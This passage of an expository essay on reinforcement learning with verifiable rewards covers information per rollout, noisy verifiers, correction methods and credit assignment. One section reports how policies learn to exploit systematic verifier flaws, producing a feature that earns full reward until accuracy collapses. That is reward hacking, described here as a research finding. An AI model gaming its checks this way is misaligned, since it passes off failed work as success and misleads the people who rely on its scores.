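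On this basis, Schulman counts 5.3 million bits for DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts. For mathematics, even that is a high estimate. Suppose sixteen attempts at a problem give sixteen different answers. At most one can be right, so only seventeen patterns of verdicts are possible, and the whole group carries at most $\log_2 17$, or about 4.1 bits, instead of 16. If every problem in the run had been like this, the total would have been at most 1.4 million bits.

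The capacity argument also casts doubt on one of Ord's checks. He supported his figure of 3 bits per token by dividing GPT-4's storage, which he estimated at about 30 bits for each of a trillion parameters, by its ten trillion training tokens. Schulman cites research in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 could store only 0.2 bits per training token. That is still 2,000 times the per-token yield of a 10,000-token rollout, so Ord's conclusion holds.

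Schulman limits the one-bit claim to policy-gradient methods. A learner that also predicts what its environment will do next could learn much more from the same rollout. It might find out from a failed sale, for example, that a competitor had cut its price.

### How noise shrinks the bit

These counts assume that the verdict depends only on what the policy did. Suppose instead that a careless grader reverses 40% of the verdicts on a task with a 50% pass rate. The grader is still right 60% of the time, but each verdict carries only $1-H(0.4)$, or about 0.03 bits, so it takes at least 34 of them to match the information in one clean verdict. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) models a faulty verifier in this way, as a noisy channel with separate error rates for right and wrong answers.

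Luck in the outcome has the same effect. Suppose an outcome occurs 51% of the time after one action and 49% of the time after the other. Someone who sees only the outcome, and thought both actions equally likely, learns about 0.0003 bits about which one the policy took. A policy knows what it did, but it learns equally little about which action is better. The outcome $Y$ still has an entropy of one bit, which splits into two parts:

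$$H(Y)=I(Y;Z)+H(Y\mid Z)$$

$Z$ is the fact to be learned, which action is better. The first part, here 0.0003 bits, is the information about $Z$. The second part, 0.9997 bits, is the uncertainty that would remain even if $Z$ were known, and it comes entirely from luck. The table applies this split to several cases. It assumes that the two success rates are known, so the learner only has to find out which action has which.

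| Feedback | Entropy of one result (bits) | Information about which action is better (bits) | Results needed for one bit, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action always works, the other never | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, with 10% of verdicts reversed | 1 | 0.53 | 2 |
| The same, with 40% of verdicts reversed | 1 | 0.03 | 34 |
| Drugs that cure 80% and 60% | 0.88 | 0.035 | 29 |
| Outcomes of 51% and 49% | 1 | 0.0003 | about 3,500 |

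When success rates are near 50% and differ by a small gap $\Delta$, one outcome provides about $0.72\,\Delta^2$ bits of information. This is consistent with the sample-size formula, which also depends on $\Delta^2$.

Noise and length each reduce the information per token, and their effects multiply. A 10,000-token rollout that ends in a verdict with a 40% error rate yields about three millionths of a bit per token, compared with Ord's ceiling of one ten-thousandth of a bit for a clean verdict.

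Patel points out that pretraining has a similar problem. No model can reliably predict the next word of "Bob's favorite color is" without information about Bob, so the actual word teaches it little. By the end of pretraining, much of the remaining prediction error is of this kind. The estimates of bits per token include this unpredictable part too, so the true gap between the two methods is smaller than the raw figures suggest.

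### Few bits about the right thing

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, accepted the arithmetic in July 2026 but disputed what others had concluded from it. Reinforcement learning often turns a model that can barely do a task into one that nearly always succeeds, within a few hundred or a few thousand updates, and strong gains sometimes appear after ten. If the number of bits were decisive, reinforcement learning should be hopeless compared with pretraining. Millidge argues that most bits in text concern word choice, names and digressions, which have nothing to do with any particular task. A reward carries at most one bit, but that bit is about success at the task.

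Millidge's main evidence is a comparison with imitation. A developer can train a model to reproduce its own successful rollouts word for word. The model then gets a signal on every token, so by a simple bit count it should learn much faster, but according to Millidge this works less well than policy gradients. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model wrote those rollouts itself and already gave most of their text a high probability. The main new information is that the verifier accepted them, which is again about one bit per rollout.

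Better evidence comes from Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They shrank LoRA until a model with seven billion parameters had only 13 adjustable numbers, stored in 208 bits. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of simple math word problems, raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions raised it to only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model learning by imitation has to store every detail of a solution, relevant or not. In reinforcement learning, features that affect success correlate with high rewards across many attempts, while the effects of irrelevant ones cancel out.

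However, 208 bits can't contain much mathematics. Morris and colleagues think the model may already have had the knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer answers. In another of their set-ups, the same model scored 88% on GSM8K before any training, so part of the gain may come from learning the expected answer format. Millidge accepts that reinforcement learning could never teach a model language from scratch. He thinks it succeeds when the required change is only a few bits away from what the model can already do.

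His reply also assumes, as he says, that the reward correctly measures success. This is nearly true in mathematics. But when the chance of success varies only between 49% and 51%, more than 99.9% of the bit is luck, which is as irrelevant to the task as the digressions in a text. Averaging can remove the luck, but it takes many results. The GSM8K run made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes, which produced 90,000 verdicts. If each verdict carried one bit, matching them would take more than 300 million results of the 51–49 kind. Few firms could collect that many, and the market would have changed before they finished.

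A reward can also be informative about the wrong thing. If the hospital's software counts absent patients as cured, the rewards may efficiently show which advice drives patients to other hospitals, and this feedback would score highly when measured in bits. Millidge criticizes pretraining for supplying plenty of information about the wrong objective, and the same criticism would then apply to learning from outcomes.

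### What a bit count predicts about capability

Bit counts are most useful as limits. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) proves one for a simple problem in which a learner chooses actions whose rewards depend on an unknown parameter. In that problem, each unit of expected reward requires at least two nats (about 2.9 bits) of information about the parameter.

They also predict, correctly, that richer feedback should save computing time. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own rollouts and a stronger teacher model scores every token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* contrasts this with reinforcement learning, in which a student learns that its answer is wrong but not where it made the mistake. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), Thinking Machines reproduced one such training recipe with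 a fraction of the compute that reinforcement learning needs.

Storing a skill can take far fewer bits than finding it. *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), from the investment firm Bridgewater, shows that what a four-billion-parameter model learned from RLVR can be compressed into a few kilobytes and still guarantee higher accuracy on new problems of the same kind than the model had before RLVR. Training a large teacher first and then distilling its skill into a tiny set of adjustable parameters worked better than running reinforcement learning directly on those parameters, which gave a guaranteed accuracy about 15% lower on average.

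Bit counts are much less useful for predicting how fast a model will improve. In *How well does RL scale?* (2025), Ord estimated from OpenAI's charts that raising an AIME score from 20% to 80% takes about 100 times more compute when the model answers, or 10,000 times more in reinforcement learning. He thought this slow progress was consistent with the shortage of information. A commenter replied that if reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much compute per bit, the curve of performance against the logarithm of compute would shift sideways without changing slope.

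Ord conceded that his theory did not have quite the right shape to explain the data, though it might explain part of them. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rollouts grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 during training. If length rises in proportion to the number of rollouts so far, total computing rises with the square of that number, so 100 times the computing produces only ten times as many verdicts. Reinforcement learning would then need twice as many tenfold increases in computing as pretraining for the same gain. Ord's rough estimate was three times as many.

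Ord also hypothesizes that reinforcement learning will produce deep ability in the trained tasks and fewer unplanned abilities elsewhere. He reasons that pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody chose to train, while a few bits of reward can improve only the skills that earn it. The bit count alone can't settle whether he is right, because it doesn't show whether the few things a model learned are useful in other tasks.

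It also doesn't show how much a model still has to learn. Suppose one wording of a renewal reminder succeeds 51% of the time and every alternative succeeds 49% of the time. A policy that has narrowed the choice to two wordings needs one more bit of information, which takes at least 3,500 results. A policy with 1,000 equally plausible candidates needs about ten bits, which takes at least 35,000 results and probably many more, since most of its trials would compare two of the 49% wordings.

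## When the verifier makes mistakes

A grade can be wrong even when chance plays no part in the result. A mathematics checker may reject 0.5 because the answer key lists 1/2, and a test suite may pass a program that fails on untested inputs. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors in RLVR. Some conclude that an imperfect verifier is good enough, and others that noisy data is destructive. Sorting the studies by the kind of error resolves most of the conflict.

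### From error rates to the direction of learning

Let $r$ be the reward the designer intended, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\tilde r$ be the reward the verifier actually gives. The false-positive rate, FPR, is the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer. The false-negative rate, FNR, is the probability that it rejects a right one, so it accepts right answers at a rate of $\text{TPR}=1-\text{FNR}$. A right answer therefore earns TPR on average and a wrong one earns FPR, which a single formula can express:

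$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r]=\text{FPR}+J\,r,\qquad J=\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$$

Statisticians call $J$ the Youden index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

If the policy solves a share $p$ of its attempts at a problem, the average observed reward is $\text{FPR}+Jp$. Subtracting this baseline gives

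$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r]-\mathbb{E}[\tilde r]=J\,(r-p)$$

The constant FPR cancels because it adds the same amount to every answer's expected reward. With a perfect verifier the advantage would be $r-p$, so the errors multiply the average advantage by $J$. If $J$ is positive, the average update is smaller but still favours right answers. If $J$ is zero, the average update favours neither right nor wrong answers, and if $J$ is negative, it favours wrong ones.

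Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, so that $J$ is 0.7, and the policy solves a hard problem only 5% of the time. Out of 100 answers, the verifier accepts an average of 4 right ones and 9.5 wrong ones. About 70% of the accepted answers are wrong, but the average update still favours right answers because the verifier accepts 80% of them and only 10% of wrong ones.

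GRPO also divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the observed rewards. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that this makes the average advantage of a right answer exceed that of a wrong one by $J/\sigma$. The verifier in the example shrinks this gap by about 30% at a 50% pass rate, and by more than half on the hard problem, because false positives raise $\sigma$ a lot when almost all rewards would otherwise be zero.

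From this gap, Rad and colleagues derive an equation for the probability $w$ that the policy answers wrongly:

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\bigl[w(1-w)\bigr]^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. The term in brackets makes learning slow when nearly all answers are wrong or nearly all are right. For any positive $J$, $w$ falls towards zero, so in this model verifier errors change how fast the policy learns but not what it converges to. This conclusion depends on unlimited training, error rates that depend only on whether an answer is correct, and a policy that sometimes gets the answer right.

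It also depends on leaving out GRPO's penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. With the penalty, training settles where the push from the reward balances the pull towards the reference. A smaller $J$ weakens the push, so training settles closer to the untrained model, and training for longer won't raise the final accuracy.

### Experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the role of $J$ on Python programming problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, on about 10,000 problems with eight attempts at each, and flipped the unit tests' verdicts at chosen rates. They left out the penalty. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the validation problems at the first attempt. The table gives the average score of five runs after 1,410 updates.

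| $J$ | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The scores rise and fall with $J$, and the policy collapses once $J$ is slightly below zero. Part of this collapse may come from the training software, which gave zero reward to answers that ran past the length limit. Rad and colleagues' runs were too short to show whether noisy training would eventually catch up with clean training.

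The two verifiers with $J=0.3$ gave different results, although the simplest version of the theory treats them alike. Rad and colleagues connect the difference to their prediction for late training, but under that prediction errors fade faster when there are no false negatives, which would favour the verifier that makes only false positives, and that verifier did worse. The gap $J/\sigma$ is a better explanation. At a pass rate of 12.8%, $\sigma$ is much larger when the verifier accepts 70% of wrong programs than when it rejects 70% of right ones. For groups of eight attempts, the average push towards right programs is about a quarter stronger with the verifier that makes only false negatives.

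Some models tolerate more noise than others. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Lv and colleagues, who reversed the rewards for a share of the questions, so that wrong answers to them earned 1 and right ones earned 0. With 40% of questions reversed, $J$ averages 0.2, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. With clean rewards, it reached 75.85%. With half reversed, it learned nothing, as the theory predicts for $J=0$. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, even though $J$ was then 0.4, which should only have slowed its learning.

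How errors are spread across attempts also matters. According to Gupta and Joshi, Plesner and colleagues flipped the unit-test verdicts for whole groups of attempts at the same problem. With up to 15% of groups flipped, the best validation score stayed within 2 points of the clean run. Flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered the score by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

A likely reason is that GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group. If all eight attempts at a problem fail and the verifier flips the whole group, every attempt earns 1 and there is still no update. If it flips each verdict independently with a probability of 10%, 57% of such groups will contain at least one false positive. A lone false positive gets an advantage of about +2.65.

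Random errors can also do lasting damage. In a study by El Mansouri and colleagues, described by Gupta and Joshi, random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. The study used a penalty for moving away from a reference model and a fixed number of passes through the data, but it left out clipping, the usual limit on the size of an update. Adding clipping back recovered about 6 points in a short test.

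*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, by Xin-Qiang Cai and colleagues, reports that training on noisy mathematics rewards also worsened a model's performance outside mathematics. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score on a test of school science questions fell from 73.9% to 43.9% after training with noisy rewards, but stayed at 73.9% after training with clean ones.

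### Errors that a policy can learn to produce

In these experiments, a policy could not seek out the verifier's mistakes. Following Egashira and colleagues, Gupta and Joshi call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. An error is systematic if it depends on another property of the answer, such as its format. A policy can learn to give its answers that property.

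Suppose a verifier is perfect except that it accepts every answer with a certain irrelevant feature. The policy solves 30% of its problems, and 1% of its answers have the feature. The false-positive rate is about 1% and $J$ is about 0.99, so the verifier looks excellent. But an answer with the feature always gets a reward of 1, while other answers average 0.3, so training makes the feature more common, which raises the false-positive rate and pushes $J$ towards zero. Eventually every answer gets full reward, and the policy may no longer solve any problems.

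Egashira and colleagues tested this on arithmetic tasks with deliberately flawed verifiers. Training with a correct verifier brought accuracy to 85.6%. With one flaw, accuracy ended at 0.6%, and with another it levelled off at 64.3%. A flaw that took effect only half the time didn't cause this damage, because it didn't add enough extra reward. The damage depended on how often, before training, the policy produced the feature that triggered the flaw, multiplied by how much extra reward that feature earned. This means a weak policy can avoid the damage if it never produces the feature, since it can't be rewarded for it.

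Using a trusted verifier every tenth update made an otherwise permanent plateau temporary, but preventing collapse required using one every second update. Even then, the policy kept producing the feature.

Language models used as verifiers are especially vulnerable to this problem. In measurements that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones, so its $J$ was about 0.90. A language model used as a verifier rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its $J$ was about 0.50. If those errors were random, training with the second verifier should still work, but more slowly.

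Cai and colleagues trained four models with each kind of reward, and all four did worse with the language-model verifier. Training with that verifier lowered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average score on six mathematics tests from 12.6% to 8.7%. Systematic errors could explain this drop, though Llama models have also done poorly when the errors were random.

A $J$ measured before training may not hold during training, even if no policy is exploiting the verifier. Gupta and Joshi cite one verifier that, without an answer key, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. These rates were measured outside reinforcement learning, so it is still uncertain how quickly $J$ falls during training.

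Systematic false negatives are usually less dangerous than systematic false positives. If a checker rejects correct answers written in an unusual notation, the model can learn to use a notation the checker accepts. These rejections may waste training time or limit how the model writes, but they don't reward wrong answers.

### Persistent errors that a policy does not exploit

Some verifiers make the same mistake every time without giving the policy a general trick to learn. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied the flaws in MBPP, a widely used set of short Python tasks. Each task comes with about three tests, and some wrong programs pass them all. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 of the tasks, using the original tests as the reward in one set of runs and about 100 additional tests per task in the other. Each set had five runs of 400 updates, and everything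 else was the same.

The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training than the stronger tests did. But on tasks that neither group had trained on, the policies trained with the stronger tests were only 0.20 points better, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. Zhang had set 1.5 points before the experiment as the largest difference that would count as harmless, and the whole interval is below that limit.

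Zhang located most of the errors before training by sampling 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counting how many passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were false positives on the tasks that this check flagged, compared with 2.1% on the others. These figures overstate the number of bad programs because the additional tests also have faults. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded false positives and found that only about 48% were wrong code.

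The false positives did not become more common during training, even when it was extended to 800 updates. The untrained model already wrote most of the same kinds of wrong program. When a right and a wrong program for the same task both passed, they received the same advantage, so training did not favor the wrong one. But in about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so only wrong programs received positive advantage.

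Two other models showed the same pattern, but all three had at most 1.5 billion parameters. A larger model trained for longer might find a shortcut that works across many tasks.

Wrong answer keys seem to do more harm. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes models trained on mathematics problems with a varying share of wrong reference answers. Gupta and Joshi explain that the wrong answers came from the model's own mistakes, so the verifier rewarded errors the model already tended to make. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose, with a measurable loss even at 20% to 30%. When every reference answer was replaced with a wrong one, accuracy was 11.4 points lower on AIME and 8.6 points lower on MATH-500 than with clean data. The model's reasoning on AIME problems also shrank from 1,343 tokens to 932.

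Those losses are surprisingly small, given that every reference answer was wrong. One possible reason is that scores can rise even when the reward contains no information. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. $J$ is zero for a random reward, so the theory predicts no systematic gain.

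*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes much of this gain to contamination: the model had probably seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. As $J$ predicts, correct rewards produced steady improvement on newly generated arithmetic problems, while random rewards made training unstable and inverted rewards led to rapid collapse.

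Other researchers attribute the gain to clipping, which may strengthen habits the model already has, or to the strength of the model. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. Whichever explanation is right, an old benchmark can make a bad reward look better than it is, so Lv's 72.02% should be treated with caution. Still, the reward must have mattered, because the same model learned nothing when the rewards for half of the questions were reversed.

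The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and most use mathematics. None of them trains a model with a faulty verifier on long tasks with many actions.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, a training program can allow for them. Cai and colleagues propose two methods. Their backward correction solves the formula for the observed reward to estimate the true one:

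$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-\text{FPR}}{J}$$

With the 10% and 20% error rates used earlier, an accepted answer gets a reward of about 1.29 and a rejected one about −0.14. Right answers then average exactly 1 and wrong answers exactly 0, the intended values. The method needs both error rates, and dividing by $J$ amplifies the remaining noise in the rewards when $J$ is small.

The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. It gives accepted answers a weight of FNR and rejected answers a weight of $\text{FNR}-1$. For a right answer, the average weight is

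$$(1-\text{FNR})\,\text{FNR}+\text{FNR}\,(\text{FNR}-1)=0$$

and for a wrong answer it is $-J$. On average, the update therefore leaves right answers alone and makes wrong ones less likely. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, right answers become more likely as a result.

Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model re-check a random 10% of rejected answers. If it overturns 20 rejections, the batch probably contains about 200 false negatives. Across the four models, combining this re-checking with the forward correction raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule-based checker. Re-checking alone beat the rule-based checker on only one of the four.

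In an artificial test where the verifier's errors depended on the format of the answer, the gain from correction was much larger. Uncorrected training ended at 17.6%, below the untrained model's 20.3%, while the forward correction reached 31.9% and the backward correction 31.2%.

It isn't obvious why the corrections help. If the error rates are the same for every problem, the uncorrected update already points in the right direction on average, and no formula can identify which verdicts were wrong. GRPO would cancel both corrections, because it subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which removes any added constant or positive factor. Cai and colleagues therefore apply the corrections without this normalization.

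The forward correction changes more than how training handles noise. If the verifier rejects all eight answers in a group, standard GRPO makes no update, while the forward correction makes all eight less likely. It also changes the balance between the reward and the pull towards the reference model. Some of the gain may come from these changes and not from knowing the error rate, since accuracy hardly changed when Cai and colleagues gave the forward correction a wrong rate.

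El Mansouri and colleagues developed a similar correction for GRPO, which Gupta and Joshi describe. It estimates the error rates beforehand on answers whose correctness is known, and it raised mathematics scores by up to 6.7 points.

A more cautious approach is to assume that some verdicts are wrong and give less weight to lopsided groups, where one wrong verdict could dominate. *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025) does this by reducing the advantages in those groups. Learning was slower at first, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B ended with an average score of 56.0% on a set of mathematics tests, compared with 51.5% under standard GRPO.

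None of this deals with errors that depend on what the policy writes. A correction based on average rates subtracts the same amount from every accepted answer, so an answer that always fools the verifier still earns more than it should. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed on wrong answer keys built from the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates. The methods of Cai and colleagues and of El Mansouri and colleagues have not been tested against errors that a policy can exploit.

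### A real outcome as a verifier

The same formulas apply when a real-world outcome serves as the verifier. If a renewal counts as a positive verdict on the reminder's wording, TPR is 0.52 because the better wording succeeds 52% of the time, and FPR is 0.50 because the weaker one succeeds 50% of the time. $J$ is the difference between the two success rates, which is 0.02 here and 0.2 for the drugs that cure 80% and 60% of patients.

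Errors in recording the outcome reduce $J$ further, because the two indices multiply. If the magazine's records miss 20% of renewals and show 10% of lapsed subscribers as renewed, $J$ is 0.7 for the recording and 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014 for the whole chain. The comparison that took 9,800 trials of each wording would then take about 20,000 of each.

The theory is somewhat encouraging, since the average update favours the better wording for any positive $J$. Good and bad luck that the policy can't influence also behaves like random error, which is the milder kind. But the lowest positive $J$ in the experiments described here was 0.2 in Lv's test and 0.3 in Rad's, so they don't show whether a language model would learn at 0.02.

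In Rad's results, training at $J=0.3$ gained 1.8 to 3.2 points. If the gain shrinks in proportion to $J$, the same run at $J=0.02$ would gain 0.1 to 0.2 points, less than the 0.6 points that the policy gained from a reward with no information.

Longer training would help, but the number of rollouts needed grows roughly as $1/J^2$, as in the sample-size formula. If $J$ falls from 0.3 to 0.02, training therefore needs about 225 times as many rollouts. Rad's runs used about 164,000 rollouts each, so a comparable run would need around 37 million real outcomes. The penalty for moving away from the reference model would also be an obstacle, because a training signal this weak could hardly move the policy from its starting point.

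Noise correction helps little here. The backward formula would turn each renewal into a reward of +25 and each refusal into −25. These rewards are correct on average but vary enormously. The formula also requires the success rates of the good and bad wordings, and anyone who knew those would already know which wording to use. A second verifier can recheck a rejected answer in mathematics, but when a subscriber doesn't renew, there is usually nothing to recheck that would show whether the wording was at fault.

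A small systematic error can also make a small $J$ negative. A checker with a $J$ of 0.9 can have serious faults and still reward right answers more often than wrong ones. But suppose the magazine happens to send the weaker reminder to its more loyal readers, and 53% of them renew. $J$ is then −0.01, and the policy will learn to use the weaker wording, however many results it collects.

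## When a result is credited to the wrong action

In the last example, the readers' loyalty produced the renewals, but the weaker reminder got the credit. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which action produced a result. It is hard even when nothing outside the rollout affects the result, because a rollout can contain hundreds of actions and end in a single reward.

### Dividing one reward among many steps

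A language model working as an agent acts in turns, writing a message or command and seeing the response before writing the next one. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes two levels of credit assignment in this setting, finding which turn was critical and finding which tokens within that turn mattered. GRPO does neither because it gives every token the same advantage. *DRACO* (2026) calls this uniform advantage the method's defining limitation.

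Suppose a policy handles calls from customers who want to cancel a phone contract, and 60% of them stay. In one call, the policy makes a bad mistake but recovers, and the customer stays. The reward is 1, and GRPO subtracts the average reward of 0.60 (the table leaves out the division by the standard deviation).

| What the policy does | Customer's chance of staying, before and after | Credit from GRPO | Credit from a perfect value function |
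|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the account | 60%, 60% | +0.40 | 0 |
| Blames the customer for a late payment | 60%, 40% | +0.40 | −0.20 |
| Offers a cheaper plan | 40%, 70% | +0.40 | +0.30 |
| Confirms the offer by email | 70%, 70% | +0.40 | 0 |

GRPO makes the accusation more likely, along with everything else in the call. With a value function, the change in the predicted reward shows how much each step helped or hurt. The credits in the last column add up to only 0.10. The other 0.30 is luck, because the customer had a 70% chance of staying and did stay. *Skill or Luck?* (2024) describes a general split of this kind, between the part of a result that the agent caused and the part outside its control:

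$$R-V(s_0)=\underbrace{\sum_t\bigl[Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)\bigr]}_{\text{skill}}+\underbrace{\sum_t\bigl[V(s_{t+1})-Q(s_t,a_t)\bigr]}_{\text{luck}}$$

$V(s_t)$ is the average reward from situation $s_t$, and $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is the average reward after taking action $a_t$ there. At the end of the rollout, $V$ equals the actual reward $R$.

In practice, the split is less clean. PPO compares its value function's predictions before and after each step, using only what actually happened next. It would therefore credit the lucky 0.30 to the email, the policy's last action. If the customer leaves after the same email, the email would get −0.70. Since 70% of customers in this situation stay, the two amounts cancel on average.

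GRPO's errors also cancel out in the long run. Fewer customers stay after an accusation, so calls that contain one have a lower average reward, and the policy eventually learns to avoid accusations. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that GRPO always subtracts the value of the initial situation, when the correct baseline is the value of the current one. The paper calls the result a growing bias in tasks with many turns. The estimate of each step's advantage is wrong, but the error depends on what happened before the step and not on the action taken there, so it adds noise to the gradient without changing its average direction.

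### How routine turns drown the signal

Pernot and Retault (2026), in *Drowning in Routine*, worked out how fast this noise grows. They call a turn routine if every action the policy might take there leads to the same distribution of final rewards, and critical if the choice makes a difference. When a coding agent decides whether a bug is in the parser or the optimizer, the turn is critical. Once it has decided to look at the test failures, it can run all the tests, run the failing one or read a saved log, and its chance of fixing the bug hardly changes. The decision density is the share of turns that are critical,

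$$\rho=\frac{\bar C}{T}$$

where $\bar C$ is the average number of critical turns in a rollout and $T$ is the total number of turns.

Let $u_t$ be the direction that makes the action at turn $t$ more likely. GRPO moves the parameters by $A\,u_t$, where $A$ is the advantage of the whole rollout. At a routine turn, the action has no influence on $A$, so the average of the product is the product of the averages. The average of $u_t$ is zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1. Therefore

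$$\mathbb{E}[A\,u_t\mid s_t]=\mathbb{E}[A\mid s_t]\;\mathbb{E}[u_t\mid s_t]=0$$

In a single rollout, however, $A\,u_t$ is usually not zero. If the agent fixes the bug after running all the tests, it becomes more likely to run all the tests next time, even though running them did not affect the result. Every routine turn adds this kind of noise to the update. A perfect value function assigns a routine turn an advantage of exactly zero, so the turn adds no noise.

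Now keep the critical turns fixed and add more routine ones. The signal stays about the same size with either method. With a perfect value function the variance also stays the same, but under GRPO it grows in proportion to $T$. The gap between the two signal-to-noise ratios therefore grows as

$$\frac{\text{SNR}_{\text{turn}}}{\text{SNR}_{\text{rollout}}}\;\propto\;\sqrt{T}\;\propto\;\rho^{-1/2}$$

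If 2 turns out of 50 are critical, $\rho$ is 0.04 and $\rho^{-1/2}$ is 5. Since the signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the number of rollouts, GRPO would need on the order of 25 times as many rollouts to get an equally clear update.

That figure is close to a worst case for GRPO. The derivation assumes that the policy keeps varying its actions at routine turns. Late in training, policies often settle on one action, which produces much less noise. It also assumes that routine turns have exactly no effect, that rewards within a group differ, and that the value function is perfect. If the value function makes random errors, the ratio becomes proportional to

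$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho+\sigma_\epsilon^2}}$$

where $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ is the variance that those errors add to the update per turn. With $\rho=0.04$, an error variance of 0.12 cuts the gap from 5 to 2.5, and the saving in rollouts from a factor of 25 to about 6. Systematic errors are worse because they can point the update in the wrong direction.

Pernot and Retault tested the law in *Diluted Doors*, a simulated task in which a small neural network walks through a branching set of doors. Only one door is right at each critical point. Between these points, they inserted up to 50 routine choices, where every door leads to an equivalent place. With no routine choices, the exact value function gave a signal-to-noise ratio 2.3 times that of the GRPO-style method. With 50 routine choices after each critical one, it was 17.4 times as high. The fitted exponent was −0.508, close to the predicted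 −0.5.

The effect on learning was much smaller. With no routine choices, both methods needed about the same number of training steps to reach an average reward of 0.9, but with 50 after each critical choice, the GRPO-style method needed about twice as many as the other. On the curve fitted to these results, the ratio would be a little under two for a task with 2 critical turns in 50. The comparison also favours the value function, because it leaves out the extra rollouts Pernot and Retault used to estimate the value of each situation. They measured the signal-to-noise ratio only at the start of training, and nobody has yet measured the decision density of real tasks for language-model agents.

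*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compares PPO and GRPO on language models and control tasks. GRPO catches up with PPO when batches are large enough, and the size required grows with the length and complexity of the task. PPO's value function, or critic, was worth the extra computing at small computing budgets, but at large ones GRPO matched PPO with less computing. Learning from real outcomes should favour a critic, since a phone company can't get another 100,000 cancellations on demand but can easily use more computing on each one. The critic would have to learn from the same scarce results, though, and its errors could cancel much of the gain.

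*AgentOPSD* (2026) describes two other ways to assign credit to individual steps. RUDDER passes the final reward back to the steps responsible for it, while VinePPO estimates the value of intermediate points by running new rollouts from them. These methods need another trained model or many more rollouts. VinePPO also only works if the learner can restart from an intermediate point, which rules out a phone call with a real customer. *AgentOPSD* also describes a method that needs less computation because it takes its signal for each turn from a single pass through a teacher model.

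### Causes outside the rollout

All these methods divide a result among the policy's own actions, but the main cause may be something else. Suppose the phone company's staff offer a discount to every customer who seems likely to leave, and to nobody else. Of these at-risk customers, 30% leave despite the discount, and 35% would have left without it. Among all other customers, 10% leave. The discount reduces departures, but the company's records show that 30% of customers with a discount left, compared with 10% of those without one. This difference has two parts:

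$$0.30-0.10=\underbrace{(0.30-0.35)}_{\text{effect of the discount}}+\underbrace{(0.35-0.10)}_{\text{difference between the customers}}=-0.05+0.25$$

The 25-point difference existed before anyone offered a discount. The customers' risk of leaving is a confounder, meaning that it affects both who gets the discount and who leaves.

More data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct its direction. With 100 customers in each group, the estimated difference is 20 points in the wrong direction, with a standard error of about 5.5 points. With 10,000 in each group, the standard error falls to about 0.55 points, but the estimate stays the same. If each customer who stays counts as a positive verdict on how staff treated them, $J$ is 0.70 − 0.90 = −0.20. A policy trained to imitate whatever preceded the good results in these records would learn to stop offering discounts, and more records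 would make it learn this more reliably.

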